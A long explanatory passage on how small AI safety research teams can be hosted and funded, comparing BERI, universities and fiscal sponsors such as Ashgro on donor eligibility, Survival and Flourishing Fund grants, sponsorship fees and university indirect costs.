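Donors give money to BERI rather than to the university. A researcher who needs a laptop, a software licence or food for a workshop asks BERI, which buys it. BERI also hires experts and provides an Uber account for travel, and it charges collaborators nothing. Most of the money is for specific purposes. At the end of 2024, $3.4 million of BERI's $4.3 million in net assets was subject to donor restrictions, according to its tax return as republished in Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* and its 2024 companion.

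BERI's donors have mostly been familiar ones. By July 2022, it had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Other funders gave about $5 million, and the FTX Foundation's Future Fund gave $100,000. Some of this money paid for work outside universities. Tallinn gave about $5 million in December 2017 for a programme of grants to other organisations, and the next month BERI gave $800,000 from that programme to the Center for Applied Rationality, a training charity, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

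In 2017, BERI's executive director, with advisers, vetted each task for its likely impact and for whether somebody else would do it anyway. BERI now has an application process. Its 2023 call, *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, was open to university research groups and individual academics whose work fitted its mission. Accepted groups entered a trial programme, which is smaller and more exploratory than the main one and takes a wider range of groups. In 2024 BERI spent about $197,000 on trial collaborators and $3.7 million on its main ones, which were at Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, Princeton and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, according to the return on Siviq. Open Philanthropy gave $70,000 to enlarge the 2024 trial cohort.

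According to *BERI's 2024 Goals and Predictions*, BERI worked with 14 university collaborations at the start of 2022 and 37 groups at the start of 2024. Its full-time core staff had just grown from one person to two at the start of 2024. BERI reported 36 employees for that year, so most of them must have worked for particular programmes or groups. The highest paid was a senior policy analyst, followed by a machine-learning engineer.

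BERI's spending rose from $3.4 million in 2022 to $7.6 million in 2024, but university groups account for only part of the increase. In 2024, 43% of its spending went to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that had its own staff and did not belong to a university. BERI's revenue fell to $5.8 million that year.

BERI says on its 2026 home page that it has supported more than 150 groups and projects and more than 550 people since 2017, with over $33 million in programme spending. The same page also lists "over 115" groups and projects, so the count is approximate. BERI's tax returns add up to about $31 million in total spending up to the end of 2024, so either BERI became much smaller after that or the $33 million figure is out of date. BERI now also acts as a fiscal sponsor, so a team with no professor could approach it too.

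### A workaround or a partnership?

BERI's existence could show that university money is too hard to spend quickly. It could also show that a group does best with two hosts, each doing what the other cannot.

One reason to accept the first reading is that academic groups ask BERI to pay for food, software and taxi fares. These are simple purchases, and a group would need a second charity for them only if its own university made them difficult. BERI advertises its services as things that would be "difficult or impossible" through normal university channels. In January 2022, it asked its collaborators what would have happened to their projects without it. On average, respondents thought that 35% would not have happened and another 54% would have gone ahead more slowly or with more of their own effort. One called the processes that BERI replaced "incredibly painful or impossible".

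If anything, the survey exaggerates the effect. BERI sent it to 58 people it had helped, and 28 replied. Researchers who had not found BERI very useful were probably less likely to be on the list or to reply. The percentages also give every respondent equal weight, although some had many more projects than others. The answers are guesses about what would have happened without BERI, from people who receive a free service and want it to continue. Even if the true share of projects that depended on BERI were half what the survey found, it would still be about one in six.

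The case for a partnership rests on Coefficient Giving's repeated choice to fund both universities and BERI. If universities were simply bad at spending, it could have given everything to BERI. In the InterACT example, 93% of the money went to the university. In May 2025 it supported the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, a summer research programme for students, with $244,728 to the university and $136,072 to BERI, according to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*. It also gave BERI $713,000 in 2024 to develop AI risk management frameworks and made a separate grant to Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for related work, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. BERI itself made a $250,000 grant to Stanford in 2024.

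Some of what BERI offers would be useful even if universities acted quickly. An engineer who plans to work in industry may not want a university post. One charity can also serve dozens of groups, so no group has to find its own web developer or event coordinator.

If Berkeley made its purchasing and hiring as quick as a small charity's, BERI would lose most of its university work under the first reading. Under the second, it would stop handling small expenses such as taxi fares but would still provide engineers. The evidence supports the first reading for small purchases and short contracts, where a few days' delay can stop the work. It does not show that universities are poorly suited to salaries and other large, predictable costs, since a funder that knows about BERI still sends universities most of the money in some of its paired grants.

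A pairing with BERI also depends on the university side. One survey respondent no longer qualified for BERI's help after leaving their organisation, and had to move their operations elsewhere. BERI can pay for a contractor or a conference, but it cannot provide the professor whose group makes its university programme available.

### University and fiscal sponsor compared

The table assumes comprehensive sponsorship, and a university that treats the project as its own research.

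| | University | Fiscal sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | A public charity in the US, or a state body that donors can treat as one; usually a charity in the UK | A public charity |
| Staff | The university employs them, on its own pay scales and through its own recruitment process | The sponsor employs them, usually people the project has chosen |
| Speed | Often slow to create posts and approve unusual purchases | Usually faster, but depends on the size and habits of the sponsor |
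| Credibility | A name that journals, governments and academic funders recognise | Few outsiders know the sponsor, so the project relies on its own record |
| Computing | May offer shared machines and academic discounts, often with queues | Buys commercial computing with the project's money |
| Students | Can admit and supervise them for degrees | Can pay interns and fellows but cannot award degrees |

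The two routes differ little in legal status, since the donor with $100,000 could give it to either host. The difference in hiring matters more to a team with a foreign member. US universities are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, so they do not have to enter the yearly lottery for a new employee. Fiscal sponsors often are not exempt.

A university's credibility helps most with academics and officials. A government department that would ignore a report from three strangers may read one from a Berkeley centre. The university's name does not guarantee the quality of the work, and the university owns the name and can object to how a project uses it.

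University computing is a limited advantage. Shared university machines suit work that can wait in a queue, and they may be enough for small models. Studying the most capable commercial models requires paid access, which the professor must buy through the purchasing office. CHAI is part of a major research university, but part of BERI's $1.05 million grant still went to computing for CHAI's interns.

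Of the advantages a university offers, a fiscal sponsor has the most trouble matching its access to students. A doctoral student may spend four or five years on a problem under a supervisor who can judge the work, and the university may pay part of the cost. A sponsored project can pay a fellow for a summer, but the fellow will usually need to return to a university to finish a degree. A team that wants to train researchers has a strong reason to find a professor. The three researchers already know what they want to test and have money for one year, so they would gain less from a university affiliation and could spend much of that year waiting for the university to create their posts.

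## Does a host bring in new funders?

Ashgro says in a job advertisement that its projects can access more funding because a public charity "can receive grants from pretty much any source". For examples of the projects it sponsors, it points to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants, which were funded entirely by one donor, Jaan Tallinn.

Eligibility and diversification are different benefits. A project is eligible for a funder's money when the funder's rules allow the payment. It diversifies when it gains a donor it would not otherwise have had, and so could survive if an existing donor stopped giving. A host leads to diversification only if four things are true:

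1. Some funders can give only to charities or universities.
2. A host makes the project eligible for those funders' money.
3. Those funders are willing to support hosted projects.
4. They are different from the funders the project already had.

The donor with $100,000 had already chosen the three researchers. A host would let that donor fund them, but they would still have only one donor.

### Who cannot pay a team directly

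Donor-advised funds come closest to ruling out projects that have no charitable host. Fidelity Charitable, which runs the largest such programme in the US, can generally pay only public charities, government units and private operating foundations (foundations that run their own programmes). Its donors cannot recommend grants to individuals, according to its page *Can I recommend a grant to an individual?* US tax law is slightly less strict and lets a donor-advised fund pay a company or other non-charity after the same checks that a private foundation would make.

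In 2024 donors recommended more than $14.9 billion in grants through Fidelity Charitable, about 26 times what Manifund estimates all funders gave to AI safety in 2025. These donors choose the recipients, so the three researchers would have no grant competition to enter. Donors can search Fidelity Charitable's database by a charity's name or tax number, but a project inside Ashgro has no tax number of its own. A donor would probably have to look up Ashgro and then name the project in the grant instructions.

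Ordinary foundations can use a sponsor to avoid the extra checks described earlier. For example, at the Bush Foundation, which works in Minnesota and the Dakotas, the sponsor counts as the applicant, gives its own details on the form and receives the grant (*Fiscal sponsorship information*). The foundation typically also asks to see the signed sponsorship agreement.

Funders inside AI safety are more flexible. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists charities, three universities and several companies, such as Seldon Labs PBC, as recipients. The fund also supported individual researchers, including John Wentworth, but sent the money to a charity each time. Coefficient Giving has paid universities, charities, companies and individuals.

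Some public funders are stricter, like UKERC, the British energy consortium from the previous section. The National Endowment for the Arts' *Fiscal Sponsorship* policy bars groups without their own nonprofit status from applying through a sponsor.

| Funder | Whom it pays | A project under a fiscal sponsor? | An individual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-advised accounts at Fidelity Charitable | Public charities, government units, private operating foundations | Yes, by paying the sponsor | No |
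| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 round | Charities, universities, some companies | Yes | Only through a charity |
| Coefficient Giving, past grants | Charities, universities, companies | Yes, for example through BERI | Sometimes |
| Bush Foundation | Public charities and public bodies | Yes, with the sponsor as applicant | Not under its sponsorship terms |
| National Endowment for the Arts | Organisations with their own nonprofit status, governments, tribes | No | Not through a sponsor |
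| UKERC, recent calls | Universities and approved research bodies | Only as a partner | No |

Schmidt Sciences, the OpenAI Foundation and the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, fund work through programmes with their own conditions. A team applying to one needs to check the call's rules, especially whether a host may apply and whether the lead researcher must be the host's employee.

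A fiscal sponsor makes the most difference with donor-advised funds and ordinary foundations. It makes less difference with the AI safety funders that most small teams approach first, because those funders can often pay a team without one.

### Rules a sponsor cannot get round

In about 2017 the Fiscal Sponsor Directory, a listing of American sponsors, asked several funders why they refused sponsored projects. Few could explain why. The board chair of the Hyde and Watson Foundation, which pays for capital projects around New York, said "We prefer to deal directly with the grantee" and could not remember the policy ever coming up for reconsideration. The director of the Warhol Foundation's arts programme said its rule predated her arrival almost a decade earlier. Veteran sponsors traced such rules to a 1989 article, published by the Council on Foundations, that called fiscal agency "A Trap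 for the Unwary".

A spokeswoman for the National Endowment for the Arts justified its rule by citing the tax code's ban on letting a charity's earnings benefit private individuals. That ban applies to every charity, not just fiscal sponsors, and she could not explain why the National Endowment for the Humanities had no similar rule.

Other funders accept sponsors but allow each only one application. The US Environmental Protection Agency at first barred sponsored projects from one of its grant programmes. Matthew Tejada, who ran the programme, told the directory that the agency had meant to stop large national organisations from posing as community groups, and had accidentally shut out real ones. It changed the rule after a Californian sponsor, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, complained, but according to the sponsor it then accepted only one project per sponsor. A Californian health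 funder dropped the same limit after Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs and two of its projects appealed.

Ashgro's 2024 tax return, which Siviq republishes, lists 18 projects under a single tax number. If the three researchers joined and a funder allowed Ashgro only one application, they might have to persuade Ashgro to put them forward ahead of those 18 projects.

A project can also risk losing a grant if it obtains its own charitable status before it is ready to leave its sponsor. One project at Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs faced this risk because it still had a sponsor. The sponsor's solution was for the new charity to open a bank account, accept the grant and subcontract the work back to the sponsored project.

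These barriers do not seem to affect most applications. The dance organisation DanceNYC collected data on 1,742 sponsored arts projects, and 125 of them (about 7%) said they had lost access to funding because they were sponsored. Fractured Atlas, a large arts sponsor, estimated that about 5% of its projects' applications met such a barrier. Both figures come from the arts, where many of the projects spent less than $20,000 a year and may never have approached a foundation. The true rate is probably higher for projects that apply to foundations often.

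Funders' written rules rarely show whether they accept sponsored projects, so a team usually has to ask. Of at least 120,000 funders in the Foundation Center's database, the library staff in San Francisco could find 186 whose profiles welcomed sponsored projects and none whose profiles excluded them, although several funders clearly did not accept them.

### Whether funders want hosted projects

A funder can officially accept sponsored projects and still prefer independent charities. Zettas, Ely and Andersson (2026) interviewed 68 leaders of sponsors and sponsored projects for *Considering Barriers to Funding Fiscal Sponsorship*, and concluded that funders' limited understanding and restrictive policies reduce sponsored projects' access to grants. Funders often saw the projects as less legitimate and misunderstood the sponsor's role. They also resisted paying the sponsor's costs when a budget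 described them as a fee, a problem that overlaps with caps on overhead.

Interviewees also pointed to the tax number (EIN) that a project shares with its sponsor. A foundation officer who looked up the number for an Ashgro project in 2024 would have found Ashgro's accounts, with revenue of $4.2 million and a board of three that the project did not choose. She could not have worked out what the project itself earned, spent or had left. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is On the Rise* (2023) notes that sponsors report their finances in aggregate and that projects need not publish their own, though some do so to help their fundraising. An officer who normally checks an applicant's tax returns would have to rely on whatever the project sent.

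Geography causes similar problems when a project and its sponsor are in different places. Many regional funders in the Midwest want a local grantee, so Fractured Atlas sometimes tells a project to find a second sponsor nearby. The distances can be greater in AI safety. Ashgro is a Delaware corporation, but about 38% of its 2024 spending went to work in Europe. A Berlin foundation that funds only European organisations might reject a Berlin team because its host is American, and a Delaware foundation would find little of the work happening in Delaware.

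Zettas and colleagues recommend that funders train their staff and update their guidelines, and that sponsors voluntarily publish more about their projects. Some funders already make grants to sponsored projects easier to follow. For example, the San Francisco Foundation's 2023 tax return names the projects behind its grants to several sponsors, according to Capital Research Center, a conservative group that criticises the secrecy of sponsored funding.

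The researchers interviewed only people on the receiving side of grants, not funders. A project leader knows that a foundation said no but may not know why, and "we don't fund sponsored projects" is an easy way to decline a weak proposal. The leaders also want funders to change, which could lead them to overstate the barriers. But the interviews may also miss part of the problem, because leaders cannot report grants that funders never invited them to apply for. From 68 interviews, we can identify kinds of barriers but not how often each one decides the outcome.

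The funders who spoke to the Fiscal Sponsor Directory did have exclusions that their own staff could not justify, which supports the recipients' account on that point. More recent evidence appears mixed. The *Maine Fiscal Sponsorship Landscape Analysis* (2025) found that funders were keen to help, but that their policies may obstruct sponsorship by accident. Thaddeus Squire, who co-founded a network of sponsors, described American grantmakers to the Chronicle as "curious but not yet convinced". In Europe, some funders do not yet understand or trust fiscal hosting, as sponsorship is usually called there, according to Philea's *Funders say they want social change* (2026).

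American politics may make cautious funders even more cautious. In *Setting the record straight*, Lara and Hoffman (2026) complain that federal legislation introduced that year misrepresents sponsorship as a haven for subversive activity. Both lead fiscal sponsors, and Hoffman runs the one that challenged the Environmental Protection Agency.

AI safety funders, by contrast, already fund projects through hosts. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counted 89 recommended organisations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Six hosts were to receive the money for 23 of these, about a quarter: Ashgro for eight; Lightcone Infrastructure for four; BERI, Players Philanthropy Fund and the Czech organisation Epistea for three each; and the Hack Foundation for two.

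This weakens the case for diversification. The funders most comfortable with hosts already know the field, and a small AI safety team has probably approached them. A foundation that has never funded AI safety is more likely to be unsure about the host, and it would also need to take an interest in the work. The Bush Foundation's terms let the three researchers apply through a sponsor, but a study of how language models behave under testing does not obviously fit a regional foundation's priorities.

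### Who paid Ashgro in 2024

Ashgro's tax return reports $4,187,186 in contributions for 2024, but the public version withholds the donors' names, as US law allows. American charities must publish the grants they make, however, so many grants to Ashgro appear in the funders' own returns. Grantable's *Ashgro Inc* collects these records.

For 2024 they come to $2,552,643, or 61% of what Ashgro received. The grouping below is by what each funder mainly does.

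| Kind of funder | Grants to Ashgro in 2024 | Share of the recorded total |
|---|---|---|
| Charities that run donor-advised funds | Silicon Valley Community Foundation $1,176,285; Vanguard Charitable $425,582 | 63% |
| Funders in AI safety and neighbouring communities | Effective Ventures Foundation USA $658,705; Manifund $129,187; Foresight Institute $59,200; Open Philanthropy Action Fund $31,495 | 34% |
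| Donation platform | Every.org $72,189 | 3% |

Donor-advised funds supplied the most money, which is good evidence that a host makes projects eligible for more funding. Vanguard Charitable paid Ashgro $425,582, but it could not have paid an informal team in Melbourne or London. Without a host, some projects might have received the money later through a charity of their own, or not at all.

It is harder to tell whether these donors were new. A private foundation must disclose its major donors and its grants. A charity that runs donor-advised funds publishes the recipients and the total each one received, but not which accounts the money came from. The $1,176,285 from Silicon Valley Community Foundation is listed as a single grant for general support. It could be one person's gift or dozens combined, and it could include some of the community foundation's own money. The donors could be technology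 workers who had never supported AI safety before, or wealthy people who already fund the field by other routes. The entry does not name a project either, so outsiders cannot tell whether eighteen teams shared the money or one received it all.

The second group is easier to classify. Effective Ventures was for years the legal home of the Long-Term Future Fund, and it described its grant as support for research and collaboration on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Manifund, whose legal name is Manifold for Charity, named the project that each of its grants funded. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund is the advocacy arm of what is now Coefficient Giving. The Foresight Institute, which gives research grants in AI safety and other technologies, received a grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Several of these funders also pay individuals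 or small companies, so an Ashgro project could probably have received some of this money without a host.

Every.org collects small donations from the public, so it is the most likely source of new donors in the table, but it brought in only 3%. Ashgro hosts a project called *The Fund For AI Safety*, which has a donation page on Every.org. The first supporter listed on that page, Esben Kran, leads Apart Research, which Ashgro was hosting in 2024.

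That leaves about $1.6 million with no public record of its source. Individuals who give directly and most foreign donors do not publish their gifts. Tallinn, who is Estonian, could have given much of the money or none of it.

Under the IRS's 2% limit, Ashgro could count about $128,000 from any one private donor as public support over its first three years. On its return, Ashgro reported $611,522 in private gifts above that limit and classed 90% of its support as public. That share does not prove that Ashgro has a broad base of donors, because a grant from a donor-advised fund counts as public support in full, even if one rich person recommended it. A charity could therefore pass the public support test with a handful of donors who all use such funds.

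Ashgro also reported no government grants, although government money is normal for sponsored projects in other fields. The *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (2023) found that 22% of the money projects received, $576 million of $2.6 billion, came from government. These totals come from the 100 sponsors that answered the survey, out of 696 that received it, and some of them run large public health programmes. Ashgro was two years old in 2024 and many of its researchers worked abroad, so fewer public grants were available to it. A public grant to any of its projects would fully count as diversification.

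A project does not gain its host's donors by joining, so the host may have seven recorded funders while the three researchers still have one. At the end of 2024, $2.9 million of Ashgro's $3.2 million in net assets carried donor restrictions. Ashgro could not use Vanguard Charitable's gift to one team to support another unless the donor had allowed it.

A sponsor can introduce its projects to funders as well as accept donations for them. Community Partners, a Californian sponsor, runs events where they can meet, according to Lara and Hoffman. In the survey that The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported, 61% of sponsors offered some help with building up an organisation. Ashgro reported no fundraising expenses for 2024. Its staff may introduce projects to donors informally, but a team that wants introductions should ask what to expect before signing.

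### How AI Safety Camp got $200,000

AI Safety Camp is a programme where teams of new researchers work on AI safety projects, with an emphasis on people outside the field's hubs in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Before its tenth edition, it appealed to the public for money, saying it was out of funding. It wrote that it ran another fundraiser for the eleventh, although Ashgro was by then receiving grants on its behalf. Manifund had given Ashgro $57,367 for the camp in 2024.

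The camp then applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round and received a "speculation grant" of $20,000. The fund can award these grants before the main evaluation finishes, and receiving one guarantees an applicant a full review.

Twelve evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, worked in three panels. For each applicant, an evaluator drew a curve estimating how much good each additional dollar would do. Tallinn set similar curves for how far he wanted to defer to each evaluator. Software combined the two sets of curves, and he could adjust the results at the end.

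The six members of the main panel and the three on the panel concerned with fairness recommended nothing for the camp. A simulated evaluator that averaged all the others' estimates also gave a result of zero. The recommendations of the three-member panel concerned with freedom accounted for the whole $200,000. One donor supplied the money, and at most three of his twelve advisers led him to give it. The round did not protect the camp from the risk Lewars described, that a grantee's survival depends on one person's uncertain judgement.

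The recommendation names Ashgro as the receiving charity and general support of the camp as the purpose. When the money arrives, Ashgro takes its fee and holds the rest for the camp as a restricted fund. The arrangement gave Tallinn a charity to pay. He also paid several companies in the same round, so the camp might have been able to use a company of its own instead, though the fund's list shows no payment directly to an informal group.

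All eight projects due to receive money through Ashgro in the round had the same donor. Together they were due about $1.6 million, counting half of a $593,000 grant that Ashgro shared with another charity.

The grant did push the camp towards other donors, because $110,000 of the $200,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if the camp raised money elsewhere. The fund sets a rate for each pledge, meaning the dollars it pays per dollar raised, and gives 0.5, 1 and 3 as examples. To collect the full $110,000, the camp would need to raise $220,000 at a rate of 0.5, $110,000 at a rate of 1, or about $37,000 at a rate of 3.

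The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced these matching pledges in 2025, partly to diversify funding and make grantees more independent. Applicants could choose to take some or all of their money this way, and the software gave a better score to those who did. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million in the round. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows other donors how it would have divided another $5 million or $15 million, with Ashgro projects among the recipients.

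In this case the funder pushed the camp to diversify, and Ashgro made sure the camp could accept whatever the new donors offered, including grants from donor-advised funds. That could matter a good deal to the camp, because a supporter whose charitable money is already in such a fund has no other easy way to help claim the match.

### A university centre's funders

The same round recommended $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group that studies how governments and companies should manage AI. Nearly all of that recommendation came from the fairness panel and the averaged evaluator. The grant went to the University of Oxford Development Trust Fund, which takes donations for the university, and had no matching condition. The donor was again Tallinn, who was then also funding many of Ashgro's projects. In this case the university gave an existing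 AI safety donor another organization to donate to.

The university grants described in the previous section came from much the same funders, namely Coefficient Giving, Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute. But trackers of AI safety giving are more likely to record those grants than a professor's award from a government research council, so they understate how varied a university group's income can be.

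By contrast, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large general foundation, provided $15 million to start Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in 2014. Hewlett already cared about cybersecurity, and few small AI safety teams could expect a gift of that size from a general foundation. AI safety donors paid for much of the centre's work on AI. Tallinn was to give BERI $141,000 in the 2025 round for its collaboration with the centre, and Coefficient Giving had earlier paid for related work on managing AI risks.

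A university can reach some funders that a fiscal sponsor cannot, mainly public research councils that require an academic applicant. The team needs a professor to lead the bid and a proposal that fits what the council wants to fund. The three researchers might have to present their study as ordinary computer science, which it partly is, and wait months for a decision. Any money might not arrive until after their first year had ended.

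Tallinn's 2025 grants suggest that he does not assume a university's name will bring in other donors. He was to give $101,000 to a University of Toronto group that works on language models and AI safety, and made $51,000 of it conditional on the group raising money from someone else.

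## What a host charges and what it does for the money

In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $227,000 for AI Safety Camp, plus $28,000 in matching money, and again named Ashgro as the charity to receive it. At Ashgro's published rates, fees on the $227,000 would be between $11,350 and $22,700. A university with a 50% indirect cost rate could keep about $75,700 of the same grant. These amounts alone don't show which host is better value, because hosts apply their percentages to different amounts and do different work in return.

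### How hosts charge

A fee on revenue is a share of the money coming in. If a sponsor charges 7% and a donor gives $100,000 for the three researchers' study, the sponsor takes $7,000, leaving $93,000 for the project. SparkWell, a sponsorship programme run by the charity Anti Entropy, deducts its fee from each donation as it arrives, according to SparkWell's *Fees*.

With a 7% fee on spending, a project with $100,000 could spend $93,458, because that sum plus 7% of it comes to $100,000. This is only $458 more than it could spend with a 7% fee on revenue, but the timing of the fee can matter more. Suppose the study ends early and the donor agrees to move the last $40,000 to another charity. Under the revenue fee, the project has already paid $2,800 on that money, and the new host may charge its own fee on it. Under the spending fee, the project has paid nothing on it. A sponsor might refund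 part of a revenue fee, but only the agreement can guarantee a refund.

Some sponsors turn away projects below a minimum budget. Others accept small projects but charge a minimum fee. SparkWell charges at least $10,000 over the life of a project, so its effective rate is above 7% until the project has raised about $143,000. The three researchers would pay 10% of their $100,000. A project with only a $30,000 grant, about what grantmaking.ai's winners received on average, would pay a third of it.

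Extra direct charges cover work outside the standard service, and the project pays them from its own budget. The *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026) from Superbloom, a sponsor outside AI safety, tells projects to plan for these charges. Educopia, which hosts library and publishing projects, lists special legal and accounting work separately from its routine services. According to OpenGrants' *Fiscal Sponsorship for Grant Seekers*, a low fee that leaves out payroll and insurance often costs more in the end than a higher fee that includes them.

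A university charges its indirect cost rate on a defined set of project costs, called the cost base. It adds the charge on top of those costs, so a 50% rate takes less than half of the award.

Under comprehensive sponsorship (Model A), the project belongs to the sponsor, so the fee is legally a transfer from one of the sponsor's restricted funds to pay for its administration, rather than a bill. Some funders still refuse to cover a budget item called a "fee", and the project then has to find the money from another grant.

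### Prices at sponsors that take AI safety projects

The table gives the published prices of six sponsors that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list names as receiving charities. The last column shows what each would charge on the researchers' $100,000.

| Sponsor | Fee | Charged on | Minimum | Fee on $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 5–10%, in tiers | Revenue | None listed | $5,000–$10,000 |
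| Players Philanthropy Fund | 6% | Deposits | $30,000 yearly budget | $6,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% | Spending | $100,000 yearly spending | About $6,500, if it accepts them |
| Hack Club | 7% | Revenue | None listed | $7,000 |
| SparkWell (Anti Entropy) | 7% | Money raised or received | $10,000 fee over the project's life | $10,000 |
| Rethink Priorities | Typically from 14% | Not stated | None listed | About $12,300–$14,000 |

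Ashgro's rate depends on the project's size, number of employees and complexity of purpose, according to its *FAQs*. The team should get a lower rate because it hires nobody beyond its three members and has a single aim, but its small budget may raise the rate towards 10%. For the fee, Ashgro does the accounting, legal and tax work and employs the project's leader. It also gives leaders an online portal that shows how much money they have left.

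Convergence Analysis is a charity that does its own AI safety and governance research and also hosts a few outside teams. In *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, it offers to hold grants, pay staff and contractors, file the returns, keep the books and report regularly on the balance. The team must find its own funding and recruit and manage its own people. Convergence wants programmes that will start within six months and promises a decision within two weeks of a first call. The three researchers might fall just short of its minimum, since a $100,000 grant would leave them about $93,500 to spend after the fee.

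Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also sponsors projects, charges about twice as much as Convergence and does more. According to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, its staff can run hiring rounds, help with visa applications, coordinate grant applications, train managers and organise events. It can employ people through its American and British entities, and elsewhere through an employer of record, a company that formally employs staff on another organisation's behalf. On a $500,000 award, its starting price is roughly $29,000 to $37,000 higher than Convergence's, depending on whether the 14% applies to spending or revenue. A founder who must recruit eight people in two countries could easily spend that much on recruiters and lawyers. The three researchers already have their team and mostly don't need this help, though one of them needs a visa, which might justify the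 higher price.

SparkWell aims its service at projects that intend to become independent. The fee covers monthly meetings with a liaison, training in setting up and governing an organisation, and up to six months of support after the project leaves. It employs staff through the payroll company Deel. In *Announcing SparkWell*, a member of its team distinguished it from Impact Ops, which sells operations help but does not act as a fiscal sponsor.

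Players Philanthropy Fund and Hack Club are generalist hosts, so an AI safety team may have to explain its work to the host as well as to its donors. Players Philanthropy Fund hosts about 600 projects, many of them for athletes and entertainers, and offers both main models of sponsorship. According to the Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund*, its services include bookkeeping, tax receipts, expense processing and a dedicated bank account that the project can view at any time. The fund says applicants can join in less than two weeks. Hack Club, whose legal name is the Hack Foundation, built its sponsorship software for clubs of teenage programmers and charges nothing extra for legal work, card payments or starting up.

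Other active hosts include BERI, Lightcone Infrastructure, Epistea and Beacon, which all appear in the 2026 list as recipients for other people's projects. The *Founder Toolkit* described Beacon in March 2026 as a new sponsor for researchers working on catastrophic risk. Beacon was to receive two grants in the round, one of them for the Agent Foundations Field Network, a research group that had used Ashgro the year before. A team would need a quote from each of these four hosts to compare them with those in the table.

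### How those prices compare with the wider field

In the *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023*, the best survey of American sponsors, fees at the 100 responding sponsors ranged from 1% to 15%. Sponsors with one fixed rate charged 5% to 12% of revenue. Those that offered only comprehensive sponsorship charged 8% to 12%, while those that offered only pre-approved grant sponsorship (Model C) charged 6% to 8%. The gap makes sense because a Model C sponsor does not have to run payroll or take on an employer's liabilities.

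Only 5% of the sponsors based their charge on expenses, as Convergence does, while 58% charged a fixed percentage of revenue. Eleven used flat charges, ranging from $30,000 to $666,000 a year.

The survey's stated margin of error of plus or minus 9 percentage points assumes that the 100 sponsors were a random sample, but sponsors with tidy accounts and spare staff were probably more likely to fill in a long questionnaire. The fee ranges for single-model sponsors also rest on fewer than twenty answers each. OpenGrants, a grants-information site, gives averages of 12% for Model A and 7% for Model C, from a 2025 fact sheet that draws on the same survey. The 12% average is at the very top of the 8% to 12% range, probably because the fact sheet also counted sponsors that offer both models and charge more.

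Other sources report lower typical fees. In May 2024, 96% of the 376 sponsors in the Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Directory facts* charged a percentage of revenue, most often 5% to 10%. Model C is the more common type in that directory, and only a little over a third of the sponsors listed handle payroll, so many of them provide much less than Ashgro does. Northeastern Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) gives 5% to 15% of revenue as typical.

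By these measures, most sponsors in the AI safety table are cheap for what they offer, and Rethink Priorities is expensive. Ashgro's whole range is at or below what the Field Scan would predict for the middle of comprehensive sponsorship. One reason may be that AI safety projects tend to have a few large private grants, which are easy to administer, whereas government money brings audits and raises the price. Social Good Fund, a sponsor outside the field, lists a standard 8% for Model A but up to 20% for government grants in its *Sponsorship Admin Cost*.

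Another possibility is that the fees don't cover the cost. In the Field Scan, 78% of all sponsors recovered most or all of what they spent on sponsorship, but about half of sponsors with expenses below $10 million did not (the report gives 48% in one place and 54% in another). Somebody else pays the difference, perhaps a donor to the sponsor or the sponsor's other programmes. Ashgro invites donations towards its own operations, and Convergence has its own research grants. This matters to a project because a sponsor that loses money on every client will eventually raise its price, cut its service or stop sponsoring projects.

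A low fee also doesn't help a project if no sponsor has room for it. The sponsors in the Field Scan took on 1,944 new projects in a year and turned away 897, and 28% of the sponsors had temporarily stopped accepting any, mostly because they lacked staff. Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest by the end of 2025 and supported 15 projects, though some of the 195 must have been poor fits or found another host. Convergence warns applicants that its rejections are often due to limited capacity.

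### University indirect costs

Universities divide research costs into direct and indirect. Direct costs, such as a researcher's salary, a flight to a conference or an hour of rented computing, are for one project. Indirect costs are for things many projects share, such as the building, the library and the office that negotiated the grant. The university can't measure how much of the library one study used, so it charges a percentage instead.

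On US federal grants, the percentage usually applies to "modified total direct costs". This base includes salaries, benefits, supplies, services, travel and the first $50,000 of each subaward (work under the grant that another organisation carries out). It excludes major equipment, student tuition, rent and any part of a subaward above $50,000. These rules can distort an AI project's budget. At a 50% rate, a $40,000 server adds no indirect costs because it counts as equipment, while $40,000 of rented computing adds $20,000 because it normally counts as a service, although some universities exempt it.

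Each large US university negotiates its indirect cost rate with the federal government every few years, based on its past spending. Rates of 50% to 60% or more are common for on-campus research at major universities. The off-campus rate is often about 26%, because the university provides no building and federal rules cap the administrative part of the rate at 26%. British universities calculate the full economic cost of a project, including a share of the cost of their buildings and grounds, and UKRI normally pays 80% of it.

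Private funders rarely pay the negotiated rate. Foundations commonly cap indirect costs at 10% to 15%, and a cap of 10% of direct costs is common for universities that take AI safety money. The cap can differ between two calls from the same funder, and a funder may define it as a share of the whole award, which allows slightly more than the same percentage of direct costs.

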